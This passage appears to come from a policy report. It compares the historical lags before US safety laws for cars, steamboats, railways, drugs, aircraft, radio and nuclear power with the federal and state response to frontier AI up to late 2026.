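Unlike NHTSA, the authorities in most European countries must approve a model before the maker may sell it, which they do by certifying a sample of the vehicle. Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that this system, called type approval, was slow and held back driverless cars in many countries, while the more flexible American system attracted early testing. Owens is a former acting head of NHTSA and now works for Nuro, which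 develops driverless vehicles, so he has an interest in the comparison, but he describes the difference correctly. Under the American system, a new feature is legal unless it breaks an existing standard or turns out to be defective.

The 1966 Act is a precedent for federal AI standards, recalls and penalties for false certification, but not for approval before release. A recall is an adequate remedy only if the maker can still reach the product and fix it, and if the harm done in the meantime is tolerable.

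### Twenty-eight years to an airbag

In July 1969, less than three years after the act, the agency proposed to require "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. The two main kinds were airbags and belts that closed automatically. Most Americans then refused to wear manual seat belts. Airbags became compulsory in new cars in September 1997.

The first obstacle was the courts. The agency issued a rule, and Chrysler and other companies sued. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted passive restraints in principle but sent the rule back because the test dummy was not "objective", meaning that its specifications were too loose for different laboratories to get the same result.

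As a stopgap, the agency allowed manufacturers to install an interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front buckled their seat belts. Drivers of 1974 models hated it. In October 1974, Congress banned any interlock requirement and gave itself the power to veto future rules on passive restraints.

The rule then changed with each administration. President Ford's transportation secretary dropped the requirement in favor of a trial with volunteers. President Carter's secretary restored it in 1977 for cars built from the early 1980s. President Reagan's appointees rescinded it in 1981, reasoning that most manufacturers would choose automatic belts, which owners could detach.

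The insurer State Farm challenged the repeal, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not explained why it did not consider this. The Court counted about 60 notices that the agency had published on the subject.

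The ruling did not require airbags. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered manufacturers to phase in passive restraints, but promised to cancel the order if states containing two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Many states passed such laws, but too few of the laws qualified. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in cars by 1997 and in light trucks by 1998.

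Some of the delay may have been useful. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed nearly 300 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children, and a rule in the 1970s might have put more dangerous ones on the road. But the agency estimated in 1977 that passive restraints would save about 12,000 lives a year. Even its later, much lower estimate for airbags, about 2,800 lives saved in 2017, when most people also wore seat belts, implies that each year of delay led to many deaths.

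### How many lives the standards saved

The death rate fell from 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. At the 1966 rate, about 180,000 Americans would have died on the roads in 2024 instead of about 39,000. The act cannot be credited with the whole difference, because the rate was already falling before federal standards. It fell by an average of 3.9 percent a year between 1921 and 1961, and by 2.6 percent a year between 1966 and 2024. The early gains were probably easier, so the slower decline after 1966 does not show that the standards failed, but the decline alone is little evidence that they worked.

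In a 2015 report, NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane produced the agency's best-known estimate by adding up the measured effect of each safety technology, from belts to stability control, rather than relying on the trend. He concluded that together they saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. The total includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before any rule required it. More than half of it comes from seat belts, which the agency required in 1968 but which only about one in seven drivers wore in the early 1980s. Most people began to wear them after states made it compulsory, starting with New York in 1984, so the lives saved by belts depended on both the federal standard and the state laws.

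The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the standards in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that people who feel safer drive less carefully. If new equipment cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent and drivers then have 25 percent more crashes, deaths do not change, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. To test this, he fitted an equation to death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol and the share of young drivers, and used it to predict death rates after the act. The actual rates were close to the predictions, because fewer occupants died than expected but more pedestrians did.

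The sociologist Leon Robertson replied that Peltzman's figures mixed regulated cars with motorcycles and trucks, to which most of the standards did not apply. In 1981 Robertson compared older and newer cars on the road in the same years, so he did not need to predict a trend. Occupants of the regulated cars died less often, and those cars did not kill more pedestrians. He estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives between 1975 and 1978. Other economists found some careless driving of the kind Peltzman described, but too little to cancel the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied state seat belt laws and found no significant evidence of such carelessness, although they found that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA claimed.

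Peltzman was probably wrong that the standards saved nobody, but right that official estimates leave out how people respond to safer cars. Comparison with other countries also suggests limits to what the standards achieved. According to the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, annual road deaths fell by 16 percent in the United States between 1979 and 2002, and by about half in Britain, Canada and Australia. Cars in the four countries were similar, and Evans thought that the United States had concentrated on vehicles and neglected drivers, after making the opposite mistake before 1966.

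### From standards to recalls

In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 history of NHTSA's first fifty years, Mashaw and Harfst argue that the agency largely stopped doing what Congress created it to do. Until 1974 it mainly wrote standards, some of which forced manufacturers to develop equipment they did not want. By the mid-1980s it had almost stopped writing rules and was mostly ordering recalls.

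Mashaw and Harfst blame what they call legal culture. A company could challenge a rule in court before it took effect, and the agency then had to defend its predictions about cars that nobody had built yet. In a recall case, the agency could point to a part that had already broken. Judges and Congress were much more comfortable with the second kind of argument.

Recalls are popular, but Mashaw and Harfst find that they have no demonstrable effect on overall safety, even though in some years NHTSA has recalled more vehicles than the number of new ones Americans bought. One likely reason is that few crashes begin with a broken part. In a large NHTSA survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, a vehicle fault was the critical last event before the crash in about 2 percent of cases. Many owners also never bring a recalled car in for repair.

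Rulemaking revived around 2000 because Congress ordered it, but the new rules were milder. NHTSA now usually waits until manufacturers are already adding a feature to most new cars, and then requires it in the rest. This avoids lawsuits, but much of the benefit would have come without the rule. Even an order from Congress can take a long time to carry out. In 2008 Congress told NHTSA to set a standard for rear visibility by 2011, to keep drivers from backing over small children. The agency finished the rule in 2014, and it applied to all new cars from May 2018. By then most new cars already had cameras.

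The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this history at a Senate hearing in 2013, saying that the data did not support the supposed slowdown in rules and surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting rules across agencies cannot show whether an agency carries out the purpose of its statute, and they describe NHTSA as adapting to its situation rather than failing. The airbag rule supports their account of the obstacles, though one rule cannot show how typical those obstacles were.

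Pressure from outside government filled part of the gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions* credits it with making safety a selling point and proposes a similar private tester for AI and other new technologies. Ratings work best when the buyer is the person at risk, and offer much less to pedestrians, who don't choose the cars other people drive.

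### Driverless cars

Congress is now going through a similar process with driverless cars, although this time much of the industry wants a federal law. In 2017 the House passed, without a dissenting vote, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have created a federal framework for driverless cars and overridden state rules that unreasonably restricted them. A Senate committee unanimously approved a companion bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, cities and safety groups objected to the limits on state power, trial lawyers objected to arbitration clauses that could keep injured people out of court, and unions objected to driverless trucks. Five Democratic senators, led by Dianne Feinstein of California, publicly opposed the bill. Supporters rewrote it in December 2018 and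 hoped to attach it to a spending bill, but a dispute over President Trump's border wall took up the last weeks of the session.

A second version did not pass in 2021. The third, introduced in February 2026, would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of driverless cars, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It relies on a "safety case", a documented argument by the manufacturer that its vehicle is safe enough. This would be a large change from the standards of 1967, because engineers can disagree about the same safety case, while a crash test produces numbers that different laboratories can compare.

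On February 10 a House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had sponsored it with the Ohio Republican Bob Latta, withdrew her support and voted against it. The bill had not advanced further by late November, according to FutureSearch (2026), an automated forecasting service. The service put the chance of such a law before January 3, 2027, at 1 percent.

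Rules for driverless trucks got slightly further. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a five-year, $580 billion highway bill that includes them. The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite the article's title, only the committee had approved the bill. Congress then extended the old highway law until December 11 instead of passing a new one (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). Democrats won the House in November, and Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chairman, has said he will not start again from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats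 to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Some version of the truck rules may therefore survive into 2027.

In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that this failure led to avoidable deaths. They cite more than 278,000 road deaths between 2018 and 2024, and say that a law in 2017 would have prevented some of them by spreading safer driverless cars sooner. The argument is sound in principle, since delaying a law can delay its benefits, but the number of lives lost to the missing law could be quite small. In 2018 no company was running a commercial driverless service, and federal rules did not forbid driverless cars with ordinary controls. Companies have since opened services in several cities without any new statute, so engineering probably held them back more than Congress did.

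Meanwhile, NHTSA has used the powers it received in 1966 to regulate automated driving. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it has overseen recalls of driverless cars. In July 2026 it exempted the robotaxi maker Zoox from some standards so that the company could operate 2,500 vehicles of unconventional design for two years, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The agency has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive.

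These steps mostly remove rules written for human drivers. NHTSA still has no standard for how well a computer must drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish one before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency had not yet asked for public comments when Morrison set that goal in July 2026. By then, driverless taxis had been carrying paying passengers for years, and one operator, Waymo, had recently recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed.

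## Steamboats, drugs, aircraft, radio and nuclear power

Congress took longer to pass a general safety law for cars than for steamboats, railways, drugs, aircraft, radio or nuclear power. The seventy-year delay that supporters of an AI agency cite is therefore an extreme case. But most of the faster laws were weak, and Congress took another 14 to 32 years to strengthen them.

### Steamboats

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but each state's law applied only to travel inside its borders.

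Two early steamboat disasters led to federal research but not regulation. After an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbor in 1824, a House bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers died. After about 60 people died near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers exploded. It was the first time the federal government had paid for private research. The institute's team burst test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the belief among western steamboat men that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. In 1836 the institute recommended inspections and minimum standards, but Congress ignored the advice.

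The Senate passed a steamboat safety bill in January 1838. The House did not pass it until after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati on April 25, killing about 150 people. Ten weeks after the explosion, the bill became law as the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Under the act, local federal judges appointed inspectors, and boat owners paid them $5 per inspection. Inspectors had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but Congress did not say how to test them.

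The act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, which should have made it easy for victims to sue. Few did, partly because many owners could not pay damages, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

On August 30, 1852, Congress acted again, passing a much stricter law for passenger steamboats. Seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The law placed two qualified inspectors in each of 25 ports, one for hulls and one for boilers. The boiler inspector had to test each high-pressure boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack during the test instead of exploding. Inspectors also licensed engineers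 and pilots.

Langlois and his co-authors estimated how far passengers and crew traveled on the western rivers each year from 1825 to 1860, so they could calculate the rate of explosions as well as the number. They found that the 1838 act had no measurable effect, but after the 1852 act the rate was nearly two-thirds lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. A change in 1852 fitted the data better than one in 1848, 1850, 1854 or 1856.

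The rate had already fallen by about 80 percent between the late 1820s and 1850, as builders improved boilers and gauges. Shortly before 1852, many owners also installed a pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was docked, which is when most explosions happened. The act probably caused much of the later drop, but the pump may have caused some of it.

Boats still exploded when inspectors or owners ignored the rules. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, blew up near Memphis and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a single national head and extended the stricter rules to boats that carried no passengers.

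### Railways

American railways began regular steam passenger service in 1830, and a locomotive boiler killed a fireman in South Carolina the next year. Congress first regulated railways in 1887, with a law that dealt with prices. Farmers and other shippers had complained for decades about unfair rates. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not set rates for journeys that crossed their borders, and within four months Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which created the Interstate Commerce Commission.

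Congress regulated steamboats about fifty years before it regulated railways. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* nevertheless describes railways as the first industry subject to federal regulation. This common mistake makes Congress seem slower to respond than it was.

Railway safety rules followed in 1893. Until then, brakemen often had to stand between freight cars to join them, and they ran along the roofs to turn the brakes by hand. By about 1887, George Westinghouse had adapted his air brake to long freight trains, and Ely Janney had developed a coupler that locked automatically. Railways began installing both in 1888 because they saved labor as well as lives, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*.

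Accidents mostly killed railway brakemen one at a time, and the scale of the danger became clear only when the new commission published its first accident statistics in 1889 and 1890. No single disaster prompted the law Congress passed in 1893, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, which required automatic couplers and power brakes from 1898 and let the commission extend the deadline. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* counts these as the first substantive federal safety requirements for railways.

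According to Aldrich, coupling deaths fell from 1.73 per thousand trainmen around 1890 to 0.78 in 1901, and deaths from braking fell by more than a third. The total death rate among trainmen fell by only 14 percent, because deaths from other causes rose. The act reduced deaths from the two hazards it covered, although railways would have installed some of the equipment anyway.

### Drugs

Medicine has no date of invention, but a reasonable starting point for dangerous mass-market medicines is about 1849, when Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup went on sale for teething babies. The syrup contained morphine and killed many infants, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, but nobody knows when the first infant died.

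In 1880 the Agriculture Department's chief chemist recommended a national food and drug law. Congress rejected it, and over the next 25 years members introduced more than 100 food and drug bills. One passed in June 1906, after journalists exposed filthy meatpacking plants and worthless patent medicines.

The 1906 act banned adulterated and mislabeled drugs, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that it did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. A company still did not have to test a drug before selling it.

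Congress acted much faster on vaccines and antitoxins. In late 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died from a diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. By July 1902 Congress had required makers of these products to obtain a federal license.

In 1933, the FDA asked Congress to replace the 1906 act, but the bill made little progress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. In September 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company tested the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity.

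The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. They could seize it only because its name, "Elixir Sulfanilamide", falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to remove it. In June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known, President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

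This law later protected Americans from thalidomide, a German sedative that caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the drug because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. In July 1962, newspaper reports of her refusal revived a stalled bill sponsored by Senator Estes Kefauver. President Kennedy signed it on October 10, according to FDA (2012).

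The 1962 amendments strengthened the FDA's safety review, but their best-known requirement was that companies prove a drug works. That had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, Kefauver had started his hearings in 1959 to investigate high drug prices, and other problems with the industry emerged during the hearings.

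### Aircraft

The Wright brothers first flew in 1903. In 1908, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge became the first person to die in an airplane crash, and American manufacturers began selling airplanes the next year. After the First World War, pilots could buy surplus military planes cheaply and carry passengers without any federal license.

In 1919, President Wilson sent Congress a bill to regulate flying. Legislators spent the next seven years arguing about whether one department should run both civil and military aviation, and whether Congress could regulate flights within a single state. Much of the industry wanted federal rules, because frequent crashes scared away passengers, insurers and investors. The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents and mark air routes with beacons.

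The act also required the department to promote aviation, and the department had to investigate crashes in which its own navigation aids might have been at fault. This conflict of interest became more obvious after a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico in 1935. In 1938 Congress moved oversight of civil aviation to a new independent authority with a separate board to investigate accidents.

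Air traffic control remained divided between civilian and military controllers, who sometimes directed planes through the same airspace. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Military jets hit another airliner in April 1958 and one more in May. A senator introduced a bill the day after the May collision, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act three months later. The act gave a new agency, now the FAA, authority over both civil and military use of the airspace.

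### Radio

Guglielmo Marconi brought commercial radio to the United States in 1899, mainly to send messages between ships and the shore. Radio's main danger was interference, since two stations on the same frequency can drown each other out. The navy complained that amateurs were blocking its messages.

When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, a nearby ship missed the distress calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed. Amateur stations added to the confusion ashore. Four months later, Congress passed the Radio Act, which required stations and operators to have federal licenses. Congress would probably have passed a law anyway, because the Senate had ratified an international radio treaty days before the sinking.

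The Radio Act of 1912 did not let the government refuse a license to a qualified applicant. This mattered little until broadcasting began in 1920 and hundreds of stations crowded onto a few frequencies. Broadcasters met Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover at four national conferences and asked for stronger rules. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that Hoover could not punish a station for using a frequency he had not assigned to it. Nearly 200 new stations went on the air between that July and February 1927, when Congress created the Federal Radio Commission with the power to assign frequencies and refuse licenses.

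### Nuclear power

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress spent most of that time deciding whether the military or civilians should control the technology. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the army's laboratories and factories. It also barred private companies from owning nuclear fuel or the plants that produced it.

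In 1954 Congress let companies build and own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them. The commission then had to both promote nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the commission's own safety researchers, were accusing it of playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work.

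In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. No reactor disaster prompted the split, but the 1973 oil embargo contributed to it because the Nixon administration wanted to bring energy research together.

### The lags compared

The table measures the time to each law from the technology's first commercial use in the United States and from the first death. For nuclear power, the first death is that of three operators at an army reactor in Idaho in 1961. For radio, it is the sinking of the *Titanic*, where poor use of radio contributed to the deaths. The "first law" is the first general federal law on the technology's hazards, so the table omits laws on matters such as railway prices, imported drugs, vaccines and brake fluid. The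 "law that worked" is the one that fixed the first law's main weakness, or the first law itself if it worked.

| Technology (first use, first death) | First law | Years after first use | Years after first death | Law that worked | Years after first use | Years after first death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats (1807, 1816) | 1838 | 31 | 22 | 1852 | 45 | 36 |
| Railways (1830, 1831) | 1893 | 63 | 62 | 1893 | 63 | 62 |
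| Drugs (1849, unknown) | 1906 | 57 | unknown | 1938 | 89 | unknown |
| Cars (1896, 1899) | 1966 | 70 | 67 | 1966 | 70 | 67 |
| Radio (1899, 1912) | 1912 | 13 | 0 | 1927 | 28 | 15 |
| Aircraft (1909, 1908) | 1926 | 17 | 18 | 1958 | 49 | 50 |
| Nuclear power (1957, 1961) | 1946 | −11 | −15 | 1974 | 17 | 13 |

The median lag from first use to a first law is 31 years, and to a law that worked, 49 years. Cars have the longest lag to a first law by both measures. Drugs took longer than cars to get a law that worked, though their starting date is the least certain in the table.

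Some of the choices are debatable. If the count starts at Hiroshima, the first nuclear law took one year. The 1958 date for aircraft seems late, because the 1926 act already required licensed pilots and certified planes. The table also includes only technologies that Congress eventually regulated, so it probably understates the typical lag for dangerous technologies.

The dates also suggest that Congress became faster at regulating new technologies. It rarely regulated private business in the nineteenth century, and many members doubted that the Constitution allowed it to. Radio, aircraft and nuclear power all entered commercial use after the car, and Congress passed a first law on each within 17 years. They are probably a better guide to AI than steamboats are, although each had an advantage that AI may lack.

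### What shortened the lags

Disasters sped up several laws. Congress acted ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded, four months after the *Titanic* sank, and about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths. The victims' visibility mattered more than their number. For example, a mother whose child had died from the sulfanilamide elixir wrote to President Roosevelt describing the child's last days. Langlois and his co-authors quote the historian Louis Hunter's view that the "shock of individual disasters" moved legislators more than total losses did.

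A disaster usually helped pass a law only if a bill was almost ready. The Senate had already passed the steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded, and the 1938 drug bill had been before Congress for five years. The steamboat disasters of 1824 and 1830 were also shocking but produced no law, because Congress had no agreed bill and little idea why boilers exploded. People who want an AI law after a future accident therefore have good reason to draft it beforehand. But a law drafted beforehand may address a different problem from the one the accident exposes, as the 1962 requirement that drugs be effective did.

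Industry demand for rules helped when the lack of them was costing companies money. Broadcasters could not keep listeners if other stations drowned them out, and airlines could not attract passengers who were afraid to fly. Carmakers had less reason to ask for rules, because people bought cars despite the deaths. Industry support can also weaken a law. Western steamboat owners wanted the 1852 act partly because the government would pay for inspections. Congress also dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence after owners urged it to.

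Congress acted quickly on nuclear power mostly because the government owned the technology. The government had built it in secret, so no private industry stood to lose from a law, and Congress had to decide who would control it after the war. AI is more like the car in this respect, since private companies own the leading models and already sell them to the public.

### Whether early laws are worth having

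An opponent of rapid legislation could argue from the same table that Congress should wait until it understands a technology well enough to regulate it properly. Five of the seven first laws needed major repairs, which took between 14 and 32 years. The two that worked the first time, for railways and cars, also took the longest to pass.

The railway law partly supports this argument, because by 1893 engineers had already invented the equipment that Congress required. But two cases are weak evidence that waiting improves laws, and many people died during both waits. The drug law also came after a 57-year wait, and it still did not require safety tests.

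Even if its first rules are poor, an early law is more likely to be useful if it creates a body that can collect evidence and propose improvements. The 1906 drug act gave government chemists a law to enforce, and by 1937 the agency that grew out of their bureau had 239 inspectors and chemists in the field to search for the elixir. The agency had already proposed the replacement law in 1933. The railway price law created the commission whose statistics led to the safety law six years later. The 1838 steamboat act set up no permanent agency or data collection, and it had no measurable effect on explosions.

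Steamboat explosions fell sharply after 1852, but the single national inspection service dates only from 1871. This suggests that safety laws can work without a central, expert agency to enforce them. A clear test and qualified local inspectors seem to have mattered more. The Atomic Energy Commission was central and expert from the start, but its duty to promote nuclear power undermined it.

The steamboat acts also show how a law can be specific without being as rigid as Britain's red flag law. The 1838 act was too vague to enforce. The 1852 act set a maximum pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for one standard boiler and required inspectors to rate other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with that of the standard boiler. Inspectors could therefore assess new designs without waiting for Congress to change the law.

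*Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, draws mainly on the internet and social media. Two of its lessons, on online speech and antitrust, have little to do with the cases in the table. Another is that the law still does not settle when software makers must pay for the harm they cause. Settling this would probably not be enough, since steamboat victims rarely sued even when the law presumed negligence.

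The remaining lesson is that governments may need to require AI companies to share information about risks. CSIS notes that many companies joined a federal program for sharing cyberthreat information but few contributed anything useful. The 1887 act supports this view, because it let the commission demand annual reports from the railways. Aviation shows that voluntary reporting can also work if companies trust the system. According to CSIS, airlines and manufacturers improved safety by sharing anonymous incident reports through Mitre, a nonprofit research organization, rather than sending them directly to regulators or competitors.

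## How fast US government has responded to AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By December 6, 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Three states had passed such laws, and the Trump administration had begun to restrict particular models, using powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

| Response | Date | Time since ChatGPT | Does it bind AI developers? |
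|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | 11 months | Partly, until January 2025 |
| Take It Down Act, on intimate images | May 2025 | 2 years 6 months | Mostly binds websites and people who post images |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 2 years 10 months | Yes, from January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 3 years 1 month | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Trump's order on testing before release | June 2026 | 3 years 6 months | No |
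| Export controls on two Anthropic models | June 2026 | 3 years 6 months | Yes, for 18 days |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | 3 years 7 months | Yes, from January 2027 |
| White House accord with six companies | September 2026 | 3 years 10 months | No |
| Federal law on frontier model safety | None | More than 4 years | No law |

### What Congress has done

Congress started to study AI much sooner than it studied cars. The first hearings on car design came 60 years after cars first went on sale, while a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out. Between September and December 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. At the first forum he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating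 AI, and he told reporters afterwards that everyone had raised a hand.

That agreement did not cover what the rules should be. In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a "roadmap" that proposed spending $32 billion a year on AI research and left safety rules to the committees. A House task force followed in December 2024 with 89 recommendations. Neither document led to a law on frontier models. In Liu's terms, almost all of the delay so far has been in acting on the problem rather than seeing it.

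The Take It Down Act is the main AI law Congress has passed. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote before the session ended, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The House then passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, eleven months after it was first introduced and four months after it was reintroduced.

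The lag was longer if counted from late 2017, when fake pornography made with AI began to spread online, about seven and a half years before the bill was signed. The bill moved quickly once teenage girls began to speak publicly about classmates who had made fake nude pictures of them, much as the 1938 drug law did after the sulfanilamide deaths. It also required very little of the companies that build AI models, so they had little reason to fight it. For both reasons, its speed is a poor guide to how fast Congress could pass a frontier safety law.

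Congress has also put AI provisions into its annual defense acts, mostly about how the Pentagon buys and uses the technology. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Neither step stopped the states from regulating AI. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report from June, found Congress stalled while states passed narrower laws than the ones their governors had earlier rejected. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds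 that the frontier provisions of one of the federal proposals, the Great American AI Act, closely track the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### What the states require

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. An early version would also have created a state office for frontier models. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of academics to study the subject. In their June 2025 report, they favored making companies disclose more.

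State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then drafted SB 53, which centered on disclosure. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 2025 bills focused on transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047, and they dropped some of that bill's most controversial provisions, such as developer liability. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* credits California with being the first state to act. The law applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone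 is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report problems (Center Forward, 2026).

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain serious risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. They did so by March 2026, removing the ban. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) treats the convergence between the two laws as more important than their remaining differences. One difference is that New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. New York has also gone furthest toward an agency, because it is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers.

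Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the yearly audits do not begin until 2028, more than five years after ChatGPT's release. Dunne thinks the three states coordinated their laws.

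None of the three laws requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. They are closest to self-certification, except that each company writes its own standard in its framework instead of having to meet a government one, as carmakers do with NHTSA's crash test. A company with modest commitments can therefore comply easily. Defenders answer that nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent test for frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

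The states were faster than Congress partly because their laws required less. They also faced fewer obstacles, since Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three, and none has the Senate's 60-vote rule. Even so, governors' objections stopped California's SB 1047 and weakened New York's RAISE Act.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has opposed such state laws. If that consensus holds, Congress could pass a transparency law without resolving many new questions. But it would have no state law to copy if it wanted to let an agency block the release of an AI model.

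### The executive's interventions

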